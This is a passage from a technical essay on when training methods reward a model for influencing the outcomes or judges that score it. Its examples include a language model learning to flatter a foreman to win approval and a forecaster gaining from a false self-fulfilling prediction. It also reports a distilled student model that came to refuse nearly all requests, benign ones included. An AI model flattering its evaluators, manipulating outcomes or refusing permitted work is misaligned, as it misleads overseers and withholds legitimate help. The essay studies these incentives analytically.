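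Without the extra random guesses, the expected reward on an image x with correct label y is simply p = π_θ(y|x), the probability of guessing correctly. The two gradients are

expected reward: E_{(x,y)∼D} [ ∇p ]

log-likelihood: E_{(x,y)∼D} [ ∇log p ] = E_{(x,y)∼D} [ (1/p) ∇p ].

Both averages are over the same images and labels. Guesses don't affect which image comes next or its label, so the distribution term is zero in both cases. Although this classifier is trained on purely evaluative feedback with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, it has no more incentive to influence the world than one trained with cross-entropy.

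The factor 1/p still has large practical effects. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has a thousand categories, so an untrained network guesses correctly about once in a thousand tries. Sixteen guesses at an image include a correct one only 1.6 percent of the time. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two objectives on ImageNet with the same kind of network. The network improved steadily when trained with cross-entropy but made no meaningful progress with REINFORCE, even with many guesses per image.

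Zou and colleagues used a dataset with fewer categories, CIFAR-10, which has ten. Their reward-trained network was only 2 to 3 percent less accurate than the supervised one. It also classified 56 percent of images correctly after an attack that uses the network's own gradient to find misleading changes to the pixels, compared with 5 percent for the supervised network. But misleading images made with the supervised network still fooled it. So the loss affected how the network learned and which attacks worked on it, even though the images and labels stayed the same.

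The objectives also have different optima when the same input can have different outcomes. An unmaintained machine breaks down in 70 percent of weeks. If a model guesses "breakdown" with probability q and earns 1 for a correct guess, its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. The best policy therefore always guesses "breakdown", whereas minimizing cross-entropy gives "breakdown" a probability of 0.7. Rewarding correct guesses has the same flaw as absolute error. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) likewise notes that a reward for correctness alone does not penalize overconfidence.

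The usual remedy is to have the model state a probability and reward it using a strictly proper scoring rule. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. In *GPU Forecasters* (2026), a language model predicts which of eight ranges a program's measured speed falls into. It earns 1 for the right range, plus a Brier-based reward for its stated probabilities. The programs were run before training, so the model's predictions can't affect their measured speeds.

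### Supervised updates on the model's own answers

For language models, the resemblance between the two methods extends to the update itself. Davis and Recht describe a common procedure behind several algorithms. A program takes a question x, samples M answers y_1, …, y_M from the model, gives each a weight Z_i, and moves θ in the direction

(1/M) Σ_i Z_i ∇log π_θ(y_i|x).

Each ∇log π_θ(y_i|x) is exactly the supervised update for a dataset in which y_i is the answer to x. If Z_i is 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, the procedure is REINFORCE, and it amounts to supervised training on the model's own correct answers. With C(x) as the set of correct answers, the expected update is

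Σ_{y∈C(x)} π_θ(y|x) ∇log π_θ(y|x) = Σ_{y∈C(x)} ∇π_θ(y|x) = ∇p,

where p is now the total probability of a correct answer.

Other algorithms change only the weights, so they maximize some increasing function of p, the probability of a correct answer. If a program keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of correct answers and then averages over those, it follows the gradient of log p. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, approximately follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p.

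*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* connects the objectives through the series log p = −Σ_{k≥1} (1 − p)^k / k. Keeping only the first term gives expected reward, up to a constant, and keeping all of them gives log-likelihood. To follow the gradient of the first T terms, a program needs T samples per question. It adds up the updates for the correct answers and divides by the number of correct answers, where REINFORCE divides by the number of samples. The objectives differ in how strongly they weight ∇p for hard and easy questions:

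| Objective | Weight on ∇p | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| First 16 terms of the series | (1 − (1 − p)^16)/p | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.01 |
| Log-likelihood | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |

An engineer can thus move gradually from maximizing reward to maximizing likelihood by drawing more samples, and no value of T marks the point where reinforcement learning ends. Given enough guesses per image, this method came close to cross-entropy training on ImageNet.

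Davis and Recht also run the argument in reverse. They start with an ordinary labelled dataset, sample outputs from the model until one equals the label, and then make a supervised update on that output. This takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the model's probability of producing the label, so nobody would do it in practice, but it maximizes the standard log-likelihood objective. The model generates every output it trains on and is told only whether each one is right, yet its objective is the same as if it had been shown the labels. Evaluative feedback therefore can't be what separates the two objectives. Training on the model's own outputs can't be either, as long as the questions and the standard of correctness are fixed.

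That last condition is essential. If a program chose which outputs to keep based on what happened after people acted on them, it would be selecting them for their consequences, even though it used the same supervised update.

### Forecasting events that are already over

Language models trained to forecast world events provide a larger test. Developers use questions whose answers are now known but were not yet known when the model's original training data ended.

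Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. For each question, they chose a date before the outcome was known and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model wrote its reasoning and then a probability p̂. Its reward was −(p̂ − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The model saw each real question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes led it to memorize outcomes. A later run added about 100,000 synthetic questions.

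The objective in this design is

J(θ) = E_{(x,y)∼D} E_{p̂∼π_θ(·|x)} [ −(p̂ − y)² ].

The parameters determine which forecasts the model samples, as in reinforcement learning, but D is fixed, as in supervised learning. Every event had ended before training began, so a forecast could raise the reward only by being closer to the outcome.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model in a similar way, using the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome as the reward. They accept that in expectation this maximizes the log-likelihood of the outcomes, but argue that it is more than supervised likelihood training because their method samples whole chains of reasoning and reinforces the ones that led to good forecasts, without differentiating a likelihood directly. This is a real difference in method, but it doesn't let the model affect the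 outcomes, which the paper describes as independent of the model.

In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, the forecasting company Mantic used prompts that its research system had prepared before training. All three projects improved their models considerably:

| Model | Training questions | Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
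| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 10,000 real and about 100,000 synthetic | 1,265 from Polymarket | Brier 0.215 | Brier 0.190 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus | Brier 0.247 | Brier 0.179 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 10,000 | A Metaculus tournament | 38.6 points | 45.8 points |

The 0.190 comes from combining seven forecasts per question. That score beat the 0.202 of OpenAI's much larger o1 model but not the 0.151 of the market's prices. On Mantic's scale, a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0 points and perfect foresight scores 100. The trained model finished slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

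Small details of the loss can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. When Turtel and Franklin's team used standard GRPO, 39.3 percent of the forecasts fell below 10 percent or above 90 percent. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, only 7.9 percent did. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the division distorts the forecasts. With many samples, it has roughly the effect of replacing the true probability q(k) of each outcome k with a value proportional to q(k)/σ_k, where σ_k is the spread of the rewards that the model's sampled forecasts would earn if k happened.

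For the unmaintained machine, suppose the sampled forecasts lie close to the correct value of 0.7. Under the Brier score, a small change in the forecast then affects the reward 7/3 times as much if the machine survives as it does if the machine breaks down. Dividing by the spread removes this difference, and the effective target becomes

(0.7/0.3) / (0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.84.

As the forecasts rise towards 0.84, the target rises too, and it stays above them until both reach 1. Subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the spread avoids the problem. Even so, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, report that reinforcement learning with proper scores can work in principle but degrades calibration in practice. The form of the loss clearly affects whether a forecaster reports honest probabilities, but that is a separate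 question from whether the forecaster would gain by changing the outcome.

In these three projects, the evidence was fixed before training. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model make up to three web searches per question during training, with filters to remove anything published after the forecast date. What the model reads now depends on its policy, so the distribution term is no longer zero, and training rewards searches that lead to useful evidence. The model still can't affect the event it is forecasting.

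Ye and colleagues, whose model also does its own searches, split a forecaster's expected shortfall into an information gap and a reporting gap. Suppose the workshop maintains its machine in half of all weeks, and the chance of a breakdown is 0.4 in those weeks and 0.7 in the others. Without the maintenance record, the best forecast is 0.55. Its expected Brier score is 0.15² = 0.0225 worse than that of a forecaster that uses the record, and this difference is the information gap. Reporting 0.65 instead of 0.55 adds another 0.10² = 0.01, the reporting gap. A model with fixed evidence can reduce only the reporting gap, while one that searches can reduce both. In AlphaBet, training lowered the Brier score on one benchmark from 0.731 to 0.626, using the version of the score for questions with several possible answers. Exchanging evidence between models showed that both gaps had shrunk.

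Afifi and colleagues' model scored 0.254 on 265 test questions, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 (lower is better). The questions were chosen because the market was undecided, and neither model beat the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50 percent would have scored. The clearer gain was in calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, which fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

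The same method can also run on unresolved events. In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model forecasts the next day's events every evening. The program stores the forecasts, looks up the outcomes a day later and updates the model. One sample question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F, and no forecast can change that temperature. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes training on unresolved questions with current Polymarket prices standing in for the true probabilities. Traders set those prices, so a widely read forecast could move them. Whether a forecast can affect the price used in training depends on who sees the forecast and when the program records the price, and the reward formula contains neither fact.

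### What belongs to the action and what to the data?

Changing the loss did not create an incentive in any of these cases. A distribution term in the gradient is not a reliable dividing line either, because the same training run can have such a term or lack it, depending on how someone formulates the problem.

The two-step nudge task, for example, becomes a single step if each action's reward is its whole return. There is then no distribution term, as in the frozen batch, but training still rewards the nudge for its effect because r(x, a) now includes that effect.

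We can make the opposite change to the image classifier. Each guess now leads to a state called "marked right", worth 1, or "marked wrong", worth 0, and the guess itself earns no reward. The direct term is then zero, and the whole gradient comes from the policy's effect on how often the learner reaches "marked right". The learner's states formally depend on its policy, although no guess changes an image or a label.

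The ambiguity matters in practice when the reward is a person's approval. Suppose a foreman asks a language model for a repair plan and then approves or rejects the answer. In a neutral mood, the foreman would approve a good plan with probability 0.6 and a poorer one with probability 0.5. The poorer plan comes with flattery, which puts the foreman in a generous mood with probability 0.8. In that mood, the probability of approval is 0.9. The flattering answer is therefore approved with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, which is 0.22 higher than for the good plan, so training favours the flattering answer.

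If the foreman's mood counts as part of the state, this difference splits into −0.10 for the quality of the plan and +0.32 for the change in mood. If the training program records only the request, the answer and the approval, r(x, a) combines the two numbers, and training looks like scoring answers to a fixed set of questions, with no distribution term. Barto's simple case, in which feedback evaluates one action and nothing else, therefore requires both a one-step episode and an action that has no effect on the evaluator.

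*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) proposes a way to keep an action from corrupting its own evaluation. The program samples two actions independently from the policy, has a person judge one, and carries out the other. The person gives the judgement before either action can take effect, and the update uses only the judged action. The policy still maximizes approval, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the protection comes entirely from preventing an action's effects from influencing its score. This works for a robot that might tamper with the device that records approval, but it would not help the foreman, who has to read the flattering answer to judge it.

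AlphaBet has the same kind of ambiguity. In one version, the model forecasts the same event on several dates and writes notes for the next date. Ye and colleagues reward each forecast separately and give the notes no credit for later forecasts, so the update treats notes from earlier dates as given data. If they had counted all the dates as one episode with one return, training would have rewarded notes for their effect on later forecasts.

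Each of these descriptions is mathematically consistent, so the equations alone don't determine where the action ends and the data begin. To find out whether r(x, a) rewards influence, one has to trace the causal paths from the output to its score, including any that run through the person who assigns the score.

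## Do policy-dependent data and rewarded influence always go together?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy shapes its own training data and also earns reward for the effects of its actions, whereas several widely used training methods have only one of these properties. Some train a model on situations that its own behaviour produced, but score it against answers that its behaviour cannot change. Others train a model on a dataset it does not influence, in which each example was included because of what happened after someone acted on it.

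### An expert labels the learner's own states

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert. The simplest version records the expert at work and fits a classifier to the expert's choices. But the learner's first mistake can lead to states the expert never visited, for which there are no recorded choices to copy. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), a classifier that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when it chooses the actions itself. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

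Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. That policy performs the task. For every state it reaches, the expert names the action that the expert would have taken there.
3. The program adds these pairs to the dataset and trains a new policy on everything collected so far.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, each time with the newest policy in control.

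Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one policy in the sequence falls short of the expert by at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected, and u is the most that one departure from the expert can add to this shortfall. If the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, u is small and the shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T².

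DAgger's data depend on the policy as much as a reinforcement learner's do. Its stated objective is to minimize E_{s∼d^π}[ℓ(s, π)], where the policy π appears in both the loss ℓ and the state distribution d^π. The full gradient of this objective would include a distribution term, which would reward the learner for reaching states where the expert is easy to copy.

In the workshop, this could give the learner an incentive to neglect the machine. Suppose the foreman always repairs a broken machine and maintains a running one in 80 percent of weeks, for reasons missing from the records. The learner can then copy the foreman with zero loss on Mondays when the machine is broken, while the best possible cross-entropy on other Mondays is 0.50. If the learner maintains with probability 0.8, the direct term of its gradient is zero. But less maintenance would lead to more breakdowns, and so to more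 Mondays with zero loss. Over three-week episodes, a learner that followed the full gradient would settle at 0.78, a small difference that comes entirely from the incentive to let the machine break.

DAgger has no such incentive during training, because it trains each new classifier on the collected states as a fixed dataset. The robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise classifies fitting action labels as supervised learning, even if the policy collected the data. The expert may have chosen those actions for their effects, so a learner that copies a skilled driver will also steer towards the finish line. The learner's own effects on the world determine which states the expert labels, but not which label a given state gets.

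The last line of the published DAgger algorithm is an exception, because it returns the policy that performs best on validation after the final round. If validation measures how well each policy agrees with the expert on the states that policy reaches, a policy that drifts towards easy states has an advantage, so the choice between finished policies brings the incentive back. Ross and colleagues mention in a footnote that a random choice from the sequence has the same guarantee, so an engineer can leave this selection out.

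### A teacher scores the student's own text

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. A student model writes a response, and a larger teacher model supplies its own next-token probabilities at every position. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) compared this with older methods that train the student on a fixed set of texts. On average, the on-policy method improved the student 2.1 times as much as the older ones in summarization, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic.

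Write s_t for the prompt and the tokens generated so far, a_t for the next token, π_T for the teacher, and θ̄ for the parameters that generated the responses. In the form given by Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026), in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, the loss is

L(θ) = E_{τ∼π_θ̄} [ Σ_t KL( π_θ(·|s_t) ‖ π_T(·|s_t) ) ].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In this order it is called the reverse KL, and it averages log(π_θ/π_T) over tokens drawn from the student. A stop-gradient holds both the sampled prefixes and the teacher's probabilities fixed. At θ = θ̄, the gradient is

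∇L(θ) = E_{τ∼π_θ} [ Σ_t log( π_θ(a_t|s_t) / π_T(a_t|s_t) ) ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ].

Training moves against this gradient, so tokens that the student favours more than the teacher does become less likely. The formula looks like REINFORCE with log(π_T/π_θ) as the reward, except that each token gets credit only for its own reward, not later ones. The formula therefore contains only the direct term. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) expresses this with a discount factor γ, where γ = 0 gives this update and γ = 1 gives the full gradient. The paper also finds that γ = 0 has a practical advantage, because the update's worst-case variance grows as T² without the later rewards and as T⁴ with them.

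*MiniLLM* (2023) keeps the distribution term by minimizing the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over complete responses. If the student is able to match the teacher exactly, both methods have their minimum there. They can still behave very differently during training, as Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, discovered. They prove that the full gradient pulls the student's next-token probabilities towards a distorted version of the teacher's,

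π̄_T(v|s) ∝ π_T(v|s) exp(−K(s, v)),

where K(s, v) is the reverse KL between student and teacher over the rest of the response, once token v has been added. Suppose the teacher answers a certain request with probability 0.9 and refuses it with probability 0.1. If the models fully agree on how a refusal continues, but K is 4 after the first word of an answer, the distorted target for refusing is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9e⁻⁴) = 0.86. The student learns to refuse because refusing leads to text on which the two models agree.

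Strauss and colleagues observed this effect in a real model. They trained a Qwen3-1.7B student with a Qwen3-8B teacher on 6,000 requests, half harmful and half benign. The teacher refused 17.5 percent of the benign requests. With the full gradient, the student came to refuse nearly all the requests, both benign and harmful. With the stop-gradient, its refusal rates moved towards the teacher's. The student generated its own training text in both runs, so policy-dependent data cannot explain the difference. The same happened with a pair of Gemma models.

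The distribution term can help here when the continuation that is easiest to match also leads to a correct answer. Whether it helps or harms, the student can influence only its own text, because the requests and the teacher stay the same.

A stop-gradient offers much less protection if the teacher's probabilities already reflect outcomes. Ardywibowo and colleagues show that the distillation update points in the same direction as the gradient of the student's expected return if the teacher is

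π_T(a|s) ∝ π_θ̄(a|s) exp( A(s, a)/β ),

where A is the student's advantage and β is a positive constant. In the nudge example with p at 0.5, the advantages are +0.15 and −0.15, so for β = 0.1 this teacher nudges with probability 0.95. A student distilled from it learns to nudge, even though its update has no distribution term. Their own method, JOLT, trains one network in both roles. As the teacher, it sees extra information such as a verified solution and learns from outcome rewards. As the student, it learns only from the teacher. On the MATH benchmark, JOLT reached the accuracy of GRPO with one thirteenth of the generated tokens. To know whether distillation rewards influence, one therefore has to know how the teacher came by its probabilities.

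### Samples that stay inside the computer

Amortized inference has a version with fixed data and a version with policy-dependent data, and both aim at the same answer. Write z for a hidden cause, x for an observation and q_θ(z|x) for the network's probabilities. The network that diagnosed rattling bearings trained on simulated pairs, which minimizes

E_{(z,x)∼p} [ −log q_θ(z|x) ].

Up to a constant, this is the average forward KL, KL( p(·|x) ‖ q_θ(·|x) ). Here θ appears only in the loss.

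Variational inference usually draws the causes from the network itself and minimizes

E_{z∼q_θ(·|x)} [ log q_θ(z|x) − log p(z, x) ] = KL( q_θ(·|x) ‖ p(·|x) ) − log p(x),

where p(z, x) is the prior probability of the cause times the probability of the observation given that cause. Now θ also appears in the distribution, as in reinforcement learning, and log p(z, x) − log q_θ(z|x) plays the part of the reward.

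For a bearing that rattles, the earlier figures give p(z, x) = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for "worn" and 0.18 for "unworn". If the network gives each a probability of 0.5, the rewards are ln(0.08/0.5) = −1.83 and ln(0.18/0.5) = −1.02, so training makes "unworn" more likely. When the probabilities reach 0.31 for "worn" and 0.69 for "unworn", both rewards equal ln 0.26 = −1.35, and the network can't raise its average reward by favouring either answer. These probabilities are the Bayesian posterior, which training on simulated pairs also reaches.

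The two methods can approach the posterior at different speeds. If the network starts by giving "worn" a probability of only 0.01, the gradient formulas in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) imply that the forward KL raises the raw score for "worn" about eight times as fast as the reverse KL does. Under the reverse KL, the score for a cause rises slowly if the network rarely samples it. When the network is too simple to represent the posterior, the forward KL spreads probability over every plausible cause, while the reverse KL tends to concentrate it on a few likely ones.

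Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, handle causes with many parts, such as a list of faults that the network builds one fault at a time. Each finished object z has a positive score R(z), and the network should produce z with probability R(z)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the scores. Setting R(z) to p(z, x) makes this the posterior. If there is only one order in which to build each object, a common loss for a single object is

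( log Z_θ + log q_θ(z|x) − log p(z, x) )²,

where log q_θ adds up the log-probabilities of the steps and Z_θ is the network's estimate of Z. A learner that simply maximized R would call every rattling bearing unworn, because 0.18 is larger than 0.08. The GFlowNet's loss is zero for both answers only when Z_θ is 0.26 and the probabilities are 0.31 and 0.69.

GFlowNets often train on objects they have just built. The loss treats these samples as fixed, but the distribution term is still present. The gradient of the squared bracket with respect to the building policy is twice the bracket times ∇log q_θ. Averaged over the network's own samples, this equals twice the gradient of the reverse KL over finished objects. The bracket scores the whole object, so each step gets credit for the steps that follow it, just as the nudge got credit through return labels in the frozen batch.

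Both variational inference and GFlowNets can therefore reward an early choice, but only for its consequences within the same guess. Guessing that a bearing is worn doesn't change the bearing, and the score comes from a formula that no sample can alter. If the score were measured after people acted on a sample, the same algorithm would reward influence. A GFlowNet that wrote repair plans, with the foreman's approval as R, would produce flattering plans more often because flattery improves the foreman's mood.

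### Logs that already contain the consequences

Offline reinforcement learning trains on recorded episodes, and the learner never acts during training. Suppose the foreman's log also records the profits, and the foreman maintained the running machine in half of all weeks. An offline learner can estimate from the log how each choice affected that week's profit and the machine's condition the following Monday. Working backwards from the last week, it finds the policy of always maintaining the machine. The logged episodes earned $89.74 on average, and the new policy's expected return is $104.00. As with the frozen batch of nudge episodes, the objective rewarded effects that the log had already recorded.

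A policy's performance can depend heavily on whether its training uses recorded outcomes. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, compared several methods on standard sets of robot logs. One set comes from a simulated one-legged robot that was still learning to hop, so it contains many poor episodes. A policy trained to copy every logged action scored 18.1, on a scale where an expert gets about 100. Copying only the tenth of episodes with the highest returns raised the score to 75.9. Four offline reinforcement-learning algorithms scored between 37.2 and 95.0, and two of them did worse than this selective copying.

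Qin and Springenberg explain why filtering works so well. Let π_ref be the policy that produced the data and p_θ(τ) the probability of an episode under the new policy. The expected return can then be written as an average over the old data,

J(θ) = E_{τ∼π_ref} [ ( p_θ(τ)/π_ref(τ) ) R(τ) ].

Any positive number u is at least 1 + log u. Applying this to the ratio gives

J(θ) ≥ E_{τ∼π_ref} [ R(τ) log p_θ(τ) ] + constant.

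If R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the average on the right is the log-likelihood of the successful episodes, times a positive factor. This is the usual objective of supervised fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on expected reward. The bound loosens as the new policy moves away from the old one.

They illustrate this with two levers, one that gives a reward half the time and one that always does. In a log of random pulls, each lever appears equally often and the average reward is 3/4. The better lever accounts for two thirds of the rewarded pulls, and a policy that copies those proportions has an average reward of 5/6.

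The same filter can reward influence when it depends on the foreman's approval. Suppose a language model has written 100 good repair plans and 100 poorer ones with flattery, and the workshop keeps only the approved plans for fine-tuning. As before, the foreman approves good plans with probability 0.60 and flattering ones with probability 0.82, because flattery affects the foreman's mood.

| | Good plans | Flattering plans | Share that flatter |
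|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Approved, if flattery had no effect on mood | 60 | 50 | 45% |
| Approved, with the effect on mood | 60 | 82 | 58% |

The fine-tuning dataset contains only requests and plans, with no rewards and no mention of the foreman's mood. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy, and the model can't change any of the examples. The model still learns to flatter more than before, and the table shows that this is entirely due to flattery's effect on the foreman. Without that effect, the same filter would have made flattery rarer.

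One round changes the model only modestly. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that training without negative examples keeps a model close to the distribution its data came from, so further progress requires new samples. If the workshop has the fine-tuned model write new plans, filters them and trains on the result, each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.82/0.60. The share of flattering plans reaches 83 percent after five rounds and 96 percent after ten. Every round is supervised learning on a fixed dataset, and the data depend on the policy only because the updated model writes the plans for the next round.

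A learner can change by more than a single round's worth even when the data are fixed. Qin and Springenberg also tried weighting each example by how much more likely it has become under a recent version of the model. In the lever example, this leads to always pulling the better lever without any new data. For a 32-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on 1,000 selected reasoning examples, a restrained version of the weighting raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 56.7 to 66.7 percent, which is three more problems out of thirty. Unrestrained weighting of the approved repair plans would lead to a model that always flatters.

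Filtering mathematics answers against an answer key would not reward influence in this way, because no answer can change the key. A dataset can also contain behaviour that was selected for its consequences during another model's training. *Physical AI* describes a method called RLDG that trains specialist robot policies by reinforcement learning and then fine-tunes a general-purpose policy on recordings of them. The general-purpose policy is fine-tuned only by supervised learning, but it copies behaviour that the specialists' reinforcement learning selected for its effects.

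### What on-policy data changes in practice

Policy-dependent data measurably affects trained models, but the best-known experiments study catastrophic forgetting rather than influence. Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a model loses old abilities while learning a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. At the same performance on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than models trained on supervised examples.

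Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning both in where its answers come from and in how it uses incorrect ones, so the researchers varied the two separately on the science questions:

| | Only correct answers | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Answers from a fixed outside source | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO, which trains on pairs of good and bad answers |

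The two methods in the top row forgot little, and the two in the bottom row forgot more. Forgetting therefore depended on where the answers came from, while using incorrect answers made little difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached a similar conclusion and found that the data need not be perfectly on-policy. Supervised training on the original model's answers was not enough, but generating new answers at every pass through the questions greatly reduced forgetting.

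Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the effect to how far training moves the model. In a small experiment, a network classified handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the original network gives probability 0.3 to "4", 0.1 to "8" and 0.6 to odd digits. Rewarding any even answer tends to preserve the proportions among the even answers, which leads to 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8". Training on a supervised dataset that labels the image "8" would move the network much further, to a KL divergence of 2.30 from the original instead of 0.92. They prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the correct policy closest to the starting one.

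The model's KL divergence from the original on the new task predicted forgetting, with an R² (the share of the variation that a fitted curve explains) of 0.96 in the digit experiment and 0.71 in the language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the higher figure, from the small digit network. When the researchers trained that network on a fixed set of labels chosen to keep it as close as possible to the original, it forgot even less under supervised training than under reinforcement learning. Sampling from the current model is thus one way to limit how far training moves it, but a well-chosen fixed dataset can also do this.

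Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, separates the source of the states a model trains on from the source of the training signal. On-policy distillation and DAgger then share their source of states with reinforcement learning, but take their signal from a teacher or an expert. Nie trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and used two other benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU, to measure retained ability:

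| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average share of the original scores kept on the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.448 | 0.300 | 0.436 | |
| Mild supervised fine-tuning | 0.512 | 0.295 | 0.444 | 100% |
| Aggressive supervised fine-tuning | 0.420 | 0.245 | 0.364 | 83% |
| Distillation from the aggressively tuned model | 0.466 | 0.275 | 0.430 | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.472 | 0.290 | 0.442 | 99% |

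The student in the fourth row beat its own teacher on all three benchmarks. Nie suggests that the teacher still gave useful guidance on the student's text, while the student avoided the bad states that the teacher tended to reach on its own. This worked only when the teacher wrote short continuations of the student's text. When it supplied only next-token probabilities, the student's GSM8K score fell to 0.040. The results don't show that on-policy data is better in general, because they come from one small model, and the trained version in the table that scored highest on every benchmark used mild supervised fine-tuning on fixed data.

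These experiments measured forgetting and retained ability on tasks where a model's answer could not change the questions, the answer key or a person's judgement. They did not measure whether a model learned to influence anything, so the lower forgetting of on-policy methods is not evidence for or against an incentive to influence the world.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "consequences" means effects that the model's outputs, or the recorded outputs it learns from, have beyond the outputs themselves. The middle column shows whether the update accounts for how the policy changes its own later states.

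| Training method | Do the data depend on the policy? | Is the distribution term used? | Do consequences affect what is learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown forecasts from an old log | No | No, it is zero | No |
| DAgger | Yes | No | No, unless someone picks the final policy by its score on its own states |
| On-policy distillation with the stop-gradient | Yes | No | No, unless the teacher's probabilities reflect outcomes |
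| On-policy distillation with the full gradient | Yes | Yes | Only effects on the student's later text |
| Inference trained on simulated pairs | No | No, it is zero | No |
| Reverse-KL inference and GFlowNets trained on their own samples | Yes | Yes, if the network builds its answer in steps | Only effects on the rest of the same answer |
| Offline reinforcement learning | No | No, but estimated returns contain the same effects | Yes |
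| One round of fine-tuning on outputs filtered by outcome | No | No | Yes, if the outputs could affect the outcome |
| Reinforcement learning by the full policy gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes |

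## What happens when a forecast changes the outcome it predicts?

The breakdown forecaster learned from a log that none of its forecasts had affected, so training gave it no incentive to influence the machine. Published forecasts, however, can change the outcomes they predict. Drivers crowd onto the road that a navigation app predicts will be fastest. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes the default more likely. Social scientists have discussed such cases for almost a century, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) developed a theory of them within machine learning. It calls a prediction performative if releasing it changes the distribution of what it predicts.

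Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a bank run, in which many depositors rush to withdraw their money. Here is a simpler version. A newspaper's program publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, so the true probability after publication is

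f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.

A forecast of 0 leaves a 20 percent chance of a run, and a forecast of 1 raises the chance to 70 percent. Only a forecast of 0.4 is still correct after readers react to it. It is a fixed point, because f(0.4) = 0.4.

Suppose the program's loss is the squared error (p − y)², where y is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it does not. This is a strictly proper scoring rule. The expected loss is

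f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.1p.

The honest forecast of 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.24. A forecast of 0 has a lower expected loss, 0.20, even though the true chance of a run is then 20 percent. The expected loss is the sum of f(1 − f), which measures how unpredictable the run is, and (p − f)², which measures how wrong the forecast is. These terms are 0.24 and 0 for the honest forecast, and 0.16 and 0.04 for the forecast of 0. The false forecast makes the run more predictable, which reduces the loss by more than the inaccuracy adds.

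In this case, the false forecast also happens to make a run less likely. For a weaker bank with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the honest forecast is 0.6 and the expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1p. The program minimizes this loss by forecasting a run with certainty, which raises the true chance of a run from 60 to 80 percent.

### The performative optimum and the stable point

In the general theory, a distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of the data that appear after someone releases the model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on those data:

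PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} [ ℓ(z; θ) ].

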